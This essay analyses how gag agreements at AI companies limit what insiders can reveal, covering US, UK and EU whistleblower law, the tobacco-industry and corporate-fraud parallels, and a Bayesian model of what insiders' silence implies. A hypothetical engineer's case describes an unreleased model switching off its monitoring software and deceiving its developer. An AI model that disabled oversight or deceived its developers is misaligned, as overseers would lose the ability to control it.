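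Turner published an account of private conversations with named executives, even though doing so could breach a confidentiality agreement as well as a non-disparagement agreement. It is unclear which terms applied to him, since the reported lifetime clause comes from British contracts and he may have had an American one. He and Liguori were mainly concerned with the military use of AI, so their openness is only limited evidence of whether someone at DeepMind who knew of a hidden technical hazard would speak.

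Some current employees also speak publicly. In September Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10 per cent, though he judged current models low-risk. Anthropic tolerated this statement, which suggests that it does not try to suppress every alarming one. But Hubinger could make this forecast without revealing any confidential test results.

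Anonymous insiders made the most specific claims about unreleased systems. On 24 November Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026), that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. It also reported that these models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

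Axios's sources were probably under ordinary confidentiality agreements, which would cover details of internal tests. Because the sources are anonymous, readers cannot tell how senior they are, whether they saw the tests themselves, or how many people "many" refers to.

In these cases, people who gave their names mostly offered forecasts, opinions and accounts of policy disputes, while anonymous sources described what had happened in internal tests. Confidentiality agreements would produce this pattern, but it would also appear if most of the people who resigned had no secret evidence and were worried by public information about AI.

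## What can a bound insider lawfully disclose?

The law limits what a confidentiality or non-disparagement agreement can forbid. Those limits depend on who receives the information and usually on whether it concerns a breach of the law. An engineer whose contract forbids any mention of test results, for example, may be free to describe them to a regulator but liable for describing them to a reporter.

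Some of these laws cancel the contract term. Others only stop an employer from punishing the speaker, which helps former employees less, because the company can no longer fire them but can still sue. American protections of both kinds are scattered. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that the United States has no single federal whistleblower law, and that the rules for private companies mostly cover specific kinds of wrongdoing.

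### Regulators

The clearest American limit on gag agreements comes from securities law. Under Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), nobody may "take any action to impede" a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities violation. The official text, *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations* (eCFR), lists enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement as an example of such an action. The main exception protects certain information about a client's legal representation.

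A company can break SEC Rule 21F-17(a) without silencing anyone. The engineering firm KBR had warned witnesses in internal investigations that it might discipline them for discussing their interviews without its lawyers' permission. Holland & Knight's *Overblown?* (2022) reports that the SEC did not allege that the warning had deterred any particular employee. KBR still settled in 2015 and changed the wording. Bishop, in *SEC Settles More Rule 21F-17(a) Cases, But Has It Exceeded Its Authority?*, calls the rule "outrageously broad", but it remains in force. The rule also covers private companies. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy firm, because its separation agreements required departing staff to give up whistleblower awards.

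The rule's weakness is that it covers only securities violations. A dangerous AI model is not a securities violation in itself, though it can lead to one if the company misleads investors about the danger. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that Anthropic was pitching investors on a public share offering in October 2026. If a company left a serious known hazard out of the documents for such an offering, its staff could report the omission to the SEC.

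One or more anonymous whistleblowers used securities law against OpenAI in 2024. They filed a complaint with the SEC, and their lawyer wrote to its chair on 1 July, as ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reported. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release from the whistleblowers' law firm, lists four alleged violations:

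- OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
- Staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.
- Staff had to keep secret agreements that themselves broke securities law.
- Staff had to give up the payments that Congress created to reward whistleblowers.

These are one side's allegations, and the General Release that Vox published did let signers give information to government agencies. Both may be accurate, because the complaint concerned several kinds of agreement, including those staff signed when they joined. The whistleblowers wanted the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract containing an NDA, fine the company for each improper contract, and make it tell current and former staff about their rights. No public penalty is known to have followed.

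In a letter to Sam Altman that August, Senator Grassley (2024) asked how many employees had sought permission since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had granted it. The number of requests would be useful, but it would leave out employees who decided not to ask.

Even without a contract, a company can sue an insider over a stolen trade secret. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity from trade-secret claims to a person who discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It also covers court filings made under seal. However, the immunity provision does not mention claims for breach of contract, and it would not protect someone who disclosed secrets about a lawful but dangerous project.

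### Dangers that break no law

Many of the most serious concerns about AI involve conduct that no law forbids. A company can train a model that its own researchers don't know how to control, or give a model more access to its computers than they think wise, without breaking the law. In an open letter in June 2024, current and former OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff complained that, for this reason, ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them.

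California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly fills the gap. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. According to the statutory text on FindLaw, such a company may not make or enforce a contract that stops certain employees from reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety. The danger must result from a catastrophic risk, and the employee needs reasonable cause to believe it exists. The report can go to the state attorney general or a federal authority.

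Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of a few listed things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not qualify, and neither would a cyberattack of any size that a human directed. It also warns that staff may keep quiet because they cannot work out whether a new kind of risk meets the definition.

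This part of the law covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That may include most people who work on safety or information security, but no court has settled how far it extends. It doesn't cover contractors, although AI companies often use them to test models. A California Assembly analysis lists the removal of contractors among the amendments to the bill. The text doesn't mention former employees either, so their protection is less certain.

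SB 53 may help more staff indirectly, by making some safety failures illegal. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and avoid materially false statements about those risks. Any employee can report a violation to the government under California's older whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code. An engineer may be able to show that the company skipped a test it had promised to run, even if they cannot show that a model might kill 50 people.

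The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which is too small to matter to a company of that size. A private lawsuit is a greater threat. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. This burden matters because employers usually give another reason for the dismissal. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it fired her for discriminating against a male employee, an accusation she denies.

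New York already protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, and it sets no threshold of 50 victims. The main proposal for a similar federal law is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Grassley introduced in May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law, a security flaw that could let someone steal an advanced AI system, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger". No contract could waive these rights. A worker who suffered retaliation could get their job back and receive double their lost pay.

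Even this bill might not protect someone who reports a danger early. It covers a company's failure to respond to a danger, so an employer might argue that a report made while managers were still considering the problem came too soon.

LegisLetter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a tracking page updated in June 2026, lists no action on the bill since it was introduced and sent to committee on the same day. That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress was still working on in early December. The amendment will protect insiders only if it stays in the final defence bill and that bill becomes law.

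Congress could also weaken SB 53 by overriding state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House proposal from June that would do this, and *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a similar Senate draft from September. The final wording would determine whether either one overrides SB 53's whistleblower section.

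### Britain and the European Union

Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996 goes further in limiting gag agreements. Section 43J voids any contract term to the extent that it would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure. Google DeepMind's lifetime clause therefore cannot prevent one, whether or not Google tries to enforce it. The Act protects disclosures of information, so general criticism like Sofia Liguori's might not qualify.

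A British worker also doesn't have to identify a broken law. The worker need only reasonably believe that the information tends to show that somebody's health or safety is being endangered, or is likely to be, and that disclosing it is in the public interest. In *Kraus v Penson* (2003), a case about legal obligations, the Employment Appeal Tribunal took "likely" to mean more probable than not, and on that reading a 5 per cent chance of a disaster might be too small. A worker could reply that exposing people to a 5 per cent chance of death already endangers them.

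Workers can most easily make such disclosures to their employer or a lawyer. They can also go to a regulator on an official list if they reasonably believe the information is substantially true and within the regulator's remit. The list includes the data protection and workplace safety regulators, neither of which was set up to oversee advanced AI models.

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 likewise prevents people from signing away its protections. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has extended the directive to breaches of the Act itself. Staff can report breaches to the European Commission's AI Office as well as to national authorities.

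The directive generally protects only reports about breaches of law, but the AI Act gives employees more breaches to report. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", so a researcher in Paris who believes that an employer is ignoring such a risk can present this as a breach. A model used only internally may fall outside these duties. An engineer in San Francisco could also send the AI Office a report, but could not count on a California court to apply European protections.

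### Courts and legislatures

A confidentiality agreement does not excuse a witness from obeying a valid subpoena, so Wigand could testify in Mississippi while his was still in force. California law also voids any contract term that waives a person's right to testify about the other party's alleged crimes or sexual harassment when a court, agency or legislature has called for the testimony.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, can compel companies to provide evidence. In mid-October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Each company received 50 pages of demands covering security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A spokesperson told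 Curi that individuals at other AI companies had also received such demands, but did not name them.

If someone refuses, the FTC can ask a federal court to order compliance. By law, only the witness, the witness's lawyer and officials may attend, so an employer cannot send its own lawyer to listen in the way B&W did when Wigand testified in 1994. However, executives often share a lawyer with their employer.

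Witnesses compelled to testify answer the questions that investigators think to ask, and FTC investigators are looking for harm to consumers. They may never ask about a model that no consumer has used. The FTC also generally keeps such testimony confidential, so outsiders usually can't tell whether a witness described a serious hazard or had nothing to report.

A person who calls a congressional office without being subpoenaed has less protection. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of publicly traded companies, such as Google's parent and Meta, if they tell a member of Congress about suspected securities violations or fraud against shareholders. SB 53 protects reports to "a federal authority", but the section does not specify whether that includes Congress. Grassley's bill explicitly covers reports to members and committees of Congress.

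### Colleagues and managers

Confidentiality agreements rarely stop employees from discussing a problem with managers who already have access to the information. The greater risk is retaliation. SB 53 protects covered employees who report a catastrophic risk to a manager, or to another covered employee with authority to investigate it. Large frontier developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter.

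Employees can use the channel if they believe in good faith that a danger exists, but they are protected from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause for that belief. Someone with an honest but poorly supported suspicion could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under this section if the company identified and punished them.

The National Labor Relations Act, a federal law, protects most private-sector employees who act together over pay and working conditions, which can include talking to colleagues about them. In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), the National Labor Relations Board ruled that a Michigan hospital had broken the Act just by offering 11 furloughed workers severance agreements with broad confidentiality and non-disparagement terms. A federal appeals court upheld the result on narrower grounds in 2024, and the following year the Board's acting general counsel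 withdrew guidance that had interpreted the ruling broadly. The Board can also overrule its own decisions, so this protection is not very secure.

The Act excludes supervisors, which covers people who use independent judgment to hire, discipline or direct others. The head of a safety team who has seen every test result may have no protection under the Act, while a junior engineer on the same team has some.

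### The press

American law protects a bound insider least when they talk to a journalist. Rule 21F-17 covers only communication with SEC staff, and trade-secret immunity covers only disclosures made in confidence. The lists of recipients in SB 53 and Grassley's bill include neither the press nor private safety organisations such as METR.

In California, a separation agreement may not prohibit a former employee from telling anyone, including reporters, about unlawful acts in the workplace. But employers may still protect trade secrets and other confidential information that does not involve such acts, so this rule does little to protect a former employee who wants to disclose lawful conduct.

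Labour law can protect employees who complain to the press about their working conditions, but it gives less protection to those who warn about a product. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who had handed out leaflets attacking the quality of their station's programmes. The technicians were in a pay dispute, but the leaflets did not mention it. An engineer who told a newspaper only that the company's model was unsafe would face a similar objection.

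There are good reasons to treat officials and journalists differently. A regulator can check a claim before acting on it and keep the technical details from competitors. Publication cannot be undone, even if the warning turns out to be wrong. But a confidential report is only useful if the recipient can act on it, and an engineer could follow the official route and see nothing change. The Institute for Law & AI notes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when no law has been broken, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these catastrophic risks.

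British and European law deal with this problem by allowing public disclosure as a later step. A British worker can go to the press after raising substantially the same information with the employer or a regulator, if the worker reasonably believes it is true, is not acting for personal gain, and is behaving reasonably. The worker can skip the earlier report if the matter is exceptionally serious. The EU directive protects people who go public after authorities fail to act in time, or when they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger. A court may still disagree with the insider about what was reasonable. Publishers face separate risks, such as the tortious interference claim that CBS feared.

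### An engineer with a lawful but dangerous project

Suppose an engineer at a large frontier developer in San Francisco tests whether models obey their safety controls. In a test designed to provoke bad behaviour, an unreleased model switches off the software that monitors it. Managers read her results and decide to keep using the model internally. They have followed the company's published safety plan and told investors nothing false. She thinks the decision is reckless, but it breaks no law. She has signed an ordinary confidentiality agreement and no non-disparagement agreement.

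Her testing job probably makes her a covered employee under SB 53, and a model escaping its developer's control is one of the dangers the law lists. Her position therefore depends on how much harm she can reasonably foresee. The table compares her position with that of an engineer in London who has the same contract and results.

| Listener | San Francisco | London |
|---|---|---|
| A manager with authority over the problem | She can share the results. SB 53 bars retaliation if she has reasonable cause to believe there is a catastrophic risk | She can share the results, with protection if she reasonably believes people are likely to be endangered |
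| The state attorney general, or a listed British regulator | Protected above SB 53's threshold, doubtful below it | Protected if the matter is within the regulator's remit and she reasonably believes the information is substantially true |
| The SEC | Not protected on these facts, because nobody has misled investors | The same |
| A legislature | She must answer a valid subpoena from Congress, but a voluntary call has little clear protection | British law lists members of the House of Commons alongside regulators |
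| An outside safety evaluator | Only what the company has authorised | The same, unless she meets the conditions for wider disclosure |
| A reporter | Her general opinion, but not the test results | The results too, if she meets those conditions |

The San Francisco engineer could tell a newspaper reporter that she had resigned because she thought the company was taking unacceptable risks. If the reporter asked what she had seen, she would have to decline to answer or risk a lawsuit.

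Her position would improve if the model deceived the company and disabled its monitoring during ordinary work, in a way that materially raised the risk of catastrophe. SB 53 treats that as a critical safety incident, which the company must report to the state within 15 days. If it didn't, she could report a breach of the law, and so could any colleague who knew about it, whether or not they worked on safety.

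## What do insiders say once a gag is lifted?

The most direct way to find out what a gag agreement was hiding is to compare what people say before and after it is lifted. Good comparisons are rare because a company seldom releases former staff from an agreement until a scandal or an investigation has already made those people more willing to talk.

### Philip Morris's rat laboratory

In 1980 the cigarette maker Philip Morris hired Victor DeNoble to set up a laboratory in Richmond, Virginia, to study how nicotine affects rats. The company wanted a substitute that kept nicotine's rewarding effect on the brain but not its harm to the heart. Paul Mele, another psychologist, worked with him. DeNoble later gave his account under oath in a federal lawsuit against the tobacco companies. In *Written Direct Testimony of Victor J. DeNoble, II, Ph.D*, he said he had signed a lifelong confidentiality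 agreement when he joined.

In the laboratory's best-known experiment, each rat could press a lever that did nothing or one that injected nicotine into its vein. The rats pressed the nicotine lever more and more, and kept pressing it. DeNoble then gave some of them a drug that blocks nicotine's effects in the brain, and they stopped. Others received a drug that blocks its effects only in the rest of the body, and they carried on, so nicotine's effect on the brain was driving the behaviour. DeNoble testified that this behaviour is a hallmark of drugs with the potential for abuse but does not prove addiction by itself. The rats also worked less hard for nicotine than rats do for cocaine.

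The journal Psychopharmacology accepted a paper on these results for its September 1983 issue. In July, DeNoble's managers told him to withdraw it. The company closed the laboratory in April 1984 and had him kill the animals. He says he was told this was because the work was inconsistent with the industry's position in litigation.

In 1985 DeNoble asked Philip Morris for permission to publish, and the company refused. In 1986 he and Mele gave a talk in St. Louis anyway, on how rats develop a tolerance to nicotine, and a company lawyer wrote to tell DeNoble that he had breached his agreement. After another talk, in Washington that August, a second letter threatened "action" if it happened again. By then they had sent two papers to Psychopharmacology. One had already gone to press, but DeNoble withdrew the other, the lever-pressing study, for the second time.

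The agreement therefore did not silence the two men completely. They told other specialists about some of their results, at some risk, and stopped when the threats became more serious. In his testimony, DeNoble mentions no further attempt to speak until FDA investigators contacted him around February 1994, more than seven years later.

### What DeNoble and Mele told Congress

DeNoble told the FDA that he was under a secrecy agreement. He met congressional staff in March and the FDA's commissioner, David Kessler, in early April. Philip Morris released the two scientists from their agreements that spring, under pressure from Congress, and they testified on 28 April before a House subcommittee chaired by Henry Waxman. DeNoble did not give the terms of the release in his later testimony.

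According to the Roanoke Times (1994), DeNoble explained the search for a nicotine substitute and said the company had found some candidates but never used them, for reasons he did not know. The two men described how staff brought animals in at night to hide the work from colleagues. They said company representatives had warned them not to discuss the work after they left and photographed one of them at a professional conference. A Philip Morris executive replied that every industrial laboratory keeps its research secret for competitive reasons.

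The lever-pressing study was already public by then, because Waxman had given reporters copies four weeks earlier, as the Los Angeles Times' *Nicotine Study Suppressed, Waxman Says* (1994) reported. Philip Morris denied suppressing the study and said it had never sought an injunction against DeNoble's research. That can be true even though the company's lawyer had written DeNoble two threatening letters.

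The company also argued that there had been little to hide. Its chief executive, William Campbell, said in the hearing transcript published as Frontline's *Nicotine and Tobacco* that DeNoble had published two papers and five abstracts on related work, and that other researchers had shown nicotine's reinforcing effect by 1981. He added that the manuscript reported no physical dependence when the nicotine stopped.

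DeNoble agrees with Campbell that at least three earlier studies had found rats giving themselves nicotine, and that his own rats' behaviour did not change when they lost access to the drug. But the earlier experimenters had also used food to encourage the rats, which made it hard to isolate the effect of the nicotine. Philip Morris had therefore hidden stronger evidence for something scientists already partly knew. Jack Henningfield, a government expert on addiction, told the Deseret News that the paper's withdrawal had set the field back by at least six years.

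DeNoble's work on acetaldehyde, another chemical in cigarette smoke, was more clearly a secret. He found that rats would press a lever for a mixture of nicotine and acetaldehyde at doses that had no such effect when given separately. For a time staff had to call acetaldehyde by a code name, E-44. Executives asked which ratio of the two chemicals was most reinforcing. DeNoble testified in the lawsuit that, to his knowledge, nobody had ever published these results. He did not know whether Philip Morris had used them in a cigarette.

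Much else had changed by the time the two men spoke. ABC's report on nicotine and the FDA's inquiry had already put the industry under pressure. Two weeks before DeNoble testified, tobacco executives agreed to give the subcommittee their animal research, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cigarette Chiefs Steadfastly Deny Smoking Kills* (1994). DeNoble had left the drug industry in 1992 to work for the state of Delaware, so he had less to fear from a corporate employer. The release let him speak publicly about the experiments, but he had already begun talking to officials.

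In 1996 three more former Philip Morris officials gave the FDA sworn statements that the company had studied and adjusted nicotine levels with smokers' needs in mind. The Spokesman-Review's *Ex-Tobacco Execs* names two of them, Ian Uydess, who left in 1989, and William Farone, who was director of applied research until he left in 1984. Both spoke up years after leaving, when the FDA was collecting evidence. It is unclear whether gag agreements had bound any of the three officials.

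An insider's account also needs checking after a release. DeNoble testified that his team got the experiment to work by giving each dose faster, over three or four seconds instead of more than ten. Docuseek's *Addiction Incorporated*, a documentary about him, gives nearly the opposite explanation, that three seconds was too fast and the rats began pressing the lever once he spread the nicotine out. It also says the rats ended up "addicted", a stronger word than he used for the study under oath. The laboratory's surviving reports are a better guide to what Philip Morris knew than anyone's memory decades later.

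### Three states that narrowed NDAs

Two scientists are a very small sample. From 2019 onwards, three American states passed laws against using NDAs to hide unlawful conduct, and these laws affected far more people. *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2022) measured the effect using reviews on Glassdoor, a website where workers rate their employers.

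Average ratings fell by about 5 per cent after the laws. An employer with 3.6 stars out of five would have dropped to about 3.4. Workers also made more work-related complaints to federal agencies. Reviewers became less likely to hide details of their identity, which makes a review more credible.

The 5 per cent fall is an average across employers, many of which presumably had nothing unlawful to hide. If the laws affected the ratings of only one employer in five, those employers would have lost nearly a full star each.

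The laws that narrowed NDAs also strengthened workers' protection against retaliation for speaking out, as Sockin and colleagues note in a later version of the study. A worker who posted a harsh review after the change may have been relying on either protection, or on both. The states that pass such laws may also be places where workers are already becoming more willing to complain. Comparing the three states with others accounts for national trends, but not for a change in workers' willingness to complain that is specific to those three.

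In *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News*, Holstead, Huang and Pinto (2025) compared press coverage of firms affected by state laws that weakened NDAs on misconduct with coverage of other firms. The affected firms received significantly more coverage, and it was more negative. The increase came mainly from articles on legal issues and corporate social responsibility, and from firms with large workforces that the press already followed closely. Share prices also reacted more strongly to these articles, which suggests that investors learned something new from them.

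Employers may also behave differently when they expect their staff to talk. The 2026 draft of *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent* reports that workplace safety and other conditions improved after states limited NDAs, while Cheng, Li and Yang found more reported safety violations where states had restricted them. Both results can be right, since a company that faces more reports has more reason to fix its problems. But this makes speech after a release harder to interpret. If a company repairs a hazard because it knows its staff will soon be free to talk, they will have less to reveal.

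These studies give the best available evidence that gag agreements suppress true and useful information on a large scale. We can learn much less from them about how often someone would reveal a grave technical hazard. Only a handful of employees may know that a safety test failed, and a reviewer who mentioned it could easily be identified, whereas hundreds may know that a manager harasses people, and any of them can write a review. The laws also protect only speech about unlawful conduct, so an engineer on a dangerous but lawful project gained little from them.

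### What former OpenAI staff said after May 2024

DeNoble could describe his experiments once he was released from his confidentiality agreement. The release OpenAI gave former employees in May 2024 did not cover their confidentiality agreements, so they still could not safely describe their work.

The first group statement, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, came twelve days after OpenAI's last release messages. In it, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that prohibit criticism over risk, and to give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with boards, regulators and independent experts. Seven of the 13 signers were former OpenAI employees. Two of those seven withheld their names, as did all four current OpenAI employees who signed.

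Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the five former employees who gave their names, had never signed the exit agreement, so OpenAI's release can account for at most four of the five named signatures. Hilton and colleagues wrote that some of them feared "various forms of retaliation", and a promise not to enforce one clause would not necessarily remove that fear.

The letter's signers wrote that AI companies hold substantial non-public information about what their systems can do, how well their safeguards work and how serious the risks are. They did not reveal that information or identify any specific new hazard. They accepted that staff should protect trade secrets and avoid releasing confidential material unnecessarily, but asked companies not to punish people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

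One of the signers, William Saunders, gave more detail in September 2024, when he testified to Congress, as DeNoble had. He told a Senate subcommittee that for long periods OpenAI's security had been weak enough for him, or hundreds of other engineers, to bypass its controls and steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. This was a specific claim about a hazard that OpenAI could have confirmed or denied.

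The former employees' later group statements, including the April 2025 brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit, concerned control of the company. Goldman (2025) reports that in the same month, nine former employees and more than 20 other people asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene in OpenAI's planned restructuring.

| Date | Who spoke | New facts about a hazard | Criticism of conduct |
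|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Seven former and four current OpenAI staff, and two people from Google DeepMind | None specific | AI companies have financial reasons to avoid oversight, and their contracts keep staff from warning the public |
| September 2024 | William Saunders | Engineers could have stolen OpenAI's most advanced models | OpenAI put fast deployment ahead of rigorous testing |
| April 2025 | Twelve former staff, in the court brief | None reported | OpenAI's nonprofit should keep control of the company |
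| April 2025 | Nine former staff, in the letter to the attorneys general | None reported | The restructuring would remove safeguards on how OpenAI is run |

The June letter and the court brief together carry the names of only 13 former employees, because four people signed both. OpenAI did not publish how many people it had released from their agreements, so outsiders can't calculate what share of them spoke.

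The release also doesn't fully explain why former employees spoke out. Kokotajlo and Jan Leike had both criticised OpenAI before it freed anyone. Kelsey Piper's reports then made the exit agreements a public scandal, and reporters went looking for former employees. Someone who was nervous in April 2024 might have felt safer in June because other people were already speaking, or because OpenAI had strong reason to avoid being seen punishing a critic.

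### People who stayed silent after a release

A researcher who left OpenAI in 2023, received the release the following May and has never commented on the company may simply think that it behaves responsibly. Or she may know about an alarming test result that her confidentiality agreement still covers. If she holds equity, she may worry about being excluded from OpenAI's share sales, since the company had not promised in May 2024 that critics could take part. If she wants to keep working in AI, only a few leading companies could hire her, and some of their managers may be wary of someone who has publicly attacked a former employer.

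A former OpenAI employee who says nothing in public may have told a regulator in private, as Wigand did. She may also be one of the senior people whose mutual non-disparagement agreements OpenAI did not cancel.

The release makes her silence somewhat more informative about her opinion of OpenAI. She can now call the company reckless without breaching a non-disparagement clause, so if she and hundreds like her never do, it is a little more likely that most of them don't think it is. Her silence about a particular failed test means almost the same as before, because the contract that covers the test has not changed.

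Knowing how many people had been asked would be more useful. Former employees who volunteer an opinion are likely to be those who feel most strongly, and reporters tend to call people who have criticised the company before. An anonymous survey of everyone OpenAI released, with a published response rate, could show whether the 13 named critics were unusual. Respondents could also answer yes or no, without revealing any details, to whether they knew of a serious hazard they were not free to describe.

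### How much corporate fraud goes undetected

Counting the people who speak after being released from a confidentiality agreement cannot show how many secrets never come out. Economists have faced the same problem with corporate fraud, because official figures include only the frauds that somebody caught. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimated the share that goes undetected by studying a group of companies that suddenly came under much closer inspection.

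The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after the US Justice Department indicted it, and all its clients had to find new auditors. The new auditors had a strong reason to expose old problems quickly, because they could be blamed for any fraud they missed. The press and investors were also watching closely after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom.

Suppose that fraud was equally common among Andersen's former clients and other large companies, and that investigators exposed it at 3 per cent of the former clients but 1 per cent of the others. Normal inspection would then be catching at most one fraud in three, and fewer if the closer inspection of the former clients also missed some. The method therefore gives a minimum for the share of fraud that normal inspection misses.

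Those percentages are invented, but their ratio matches the actual result. Dyck and colleagues conclude that only about one-third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times. They also estimate that 10 per cent of large publicly traded firms are committing securities fraud in an average year. Together, these figures suggest that roughly seven in every hundred large firms are committing undetected fraud.

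The estimate holds only if Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies. If they were more dishonest, some of the extra cases reflect extra fraud, and more than one in three frauds is normally detected. This possibility is worth taking seriously because Andersen had audited Enron.

Fraud also differs from a technical hazard in two ways that suggest hazards should become public more often. People who take part in a fraud may go to prison if they confess, while an engineer who discovers a dangerous flaw has usually committed no crime. A hazard that could kill many people would probably move more insiders to speak than falsified accounts would.

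Other differences point the opposite way. Securities fraud is illegal, so American insiders can report it to a regulator despite their contracts and may collect a reward. Outside auditors check large public companies every year, and investors can profit from spotting false figures. Even so, most frauds apparently stayed hidden until a crisis brought in new auditors. A researcher with evidence of a lawful but dangerous AI project has fewer places to report it, and outsiders are far less likely to discover the project without her. The outside assessors that OpenAI let in during 2026 are the nearest equivalent to a new auditor, but OpenAI can redact their reports.

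## How much should silence change a reader's estimate?

Suppose twenty people have left a company and none has reported a hidden danger. How much their silence should reassure a reader depends on how likely they were to report a real danger and how likely they were to raise a false alarm. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, combines these chances with the reader's earlier estimate to give a new one.

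### The formula

Let H be the claim that insiders know of a grave hazard hidden from the public. The calculation needs a prior for H and four other numbers:

- s is the chance that an insider who is free to talk speaks publicly about the hazard if H is true;
- f is the chance that a free insider makes a similar claim if H is false, perhaps out of error or resentment;
- g is the share of this speech that a gag agreement suppresses, from 0 for no effect to 1 for complete silence;
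- n is the number of insiders.

If H is true, each insider under the gag speaks with probability s(1 − g) and stays silent with probability 1 − s(1 − g). If the insiders decide independently of one another, the chance that all of them stay silent is that figure multiplied by itself n times. The same reasoning with f gives the chance of total silence when H is false. The likelihood ratio of total silence is therefore:

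(1 − s(1 − g))<sup>n</sup> ÷ (1 − f(1 − g))<sup>n</sup>

To use the ratio, a reader turns the prior into odds, multiplies the odds by the ratio, and turns the result back into a probability. For example, a prior of 30 per cent gives odds of 0.30 to 0.70, or about 0.43.

### Twenty silent insiders

An illustrative case has 20 insiders (n = 20) and a prior of 30 per cent. Each insider has a 10 per cent chance of speaking about a real hazard (s = 0.10) and a 1 per cent chance of raising a false alarm (f = 0.01).

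With no gag, all twenty stay silent 12 per cent of the time if H is true (0.9<sup>20</sup>) and 82 per cent of the time if it is false (0.99<sup>20</sup>). The ratio is about 0.15, so the reader's estimate falls from 30 to 6 per cent. If a gag suppresses nine-tenths of speech, all twenty stay silent 82 per cent of the time if H is true and 98 per cent if it is false. The ratio is then about 0.83, and the estimate falls from 30 to 26 per cent.

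| Situation | Likelihood ratio of silence | Estimate, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|
| No gag | 0.15 | 6% |
| A gag suppresses half of speech | 0.40 | 15% |
| A gag suppresses 90% of speech, each insider deciding independently | 0.83 | 26% |
| One contract has a 90% chance of silencing everyone, and otherwise silences no one | 0.93 | 28% |
| A complete gag | 1 | 30% |

When insiders are not gagged, their silence is reassuring here only because so many of them are silent. One person's silence has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 divided by 0.99, or about 0.91, which hardly changes the estimate. One person's accusation has a ratio of 0.10 divided by 0.01, or 10, so it takes many silent people to offset one accuser.

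The effect of silence therefore depends on how many of the silent people could have known about the problem. A company might have lost twenty staff, only three of whom could have known about a particular failed test. If those three were free to talk and said nothing, the estimate falls only to 24 per cent. The silence of the other seventeen doesn't lower it further, because they couldn't have known about the test.

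### When one contract binds everyone

The independence assumption is the weakest part of the formula. Former employees of one company have often signed the same document, taken advice from the same few lawyers, and watched what happened to the same colleagues. A contractual threat that silences one of them may well silence them all.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that the contract has a 90 per cent chance of silencing everyone and a 10 per cent chance of silencing no one. If H is true, the chance of total silence is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.12, or about 0.91. If H is false, it is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.82, or about 0.98. The ratio of the first to the second is about 0.93, which gives an estimate of 28 per cent.

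That is close to the 26 per cent from the independent case, but the gap widens as more people leave. With 200 insiders, silence would lower the estimate to 7 per cent if they decide independently under a gag that suppresses 90 per cent of speech, but would leave it just below 30 per cent under the shared contract. The ratio for this kind of shared contract can never fall below 0.9, even if every free insider would report a real hazard and none would report a false one. This is because the contract usually silences everyone, however many insiders there are.

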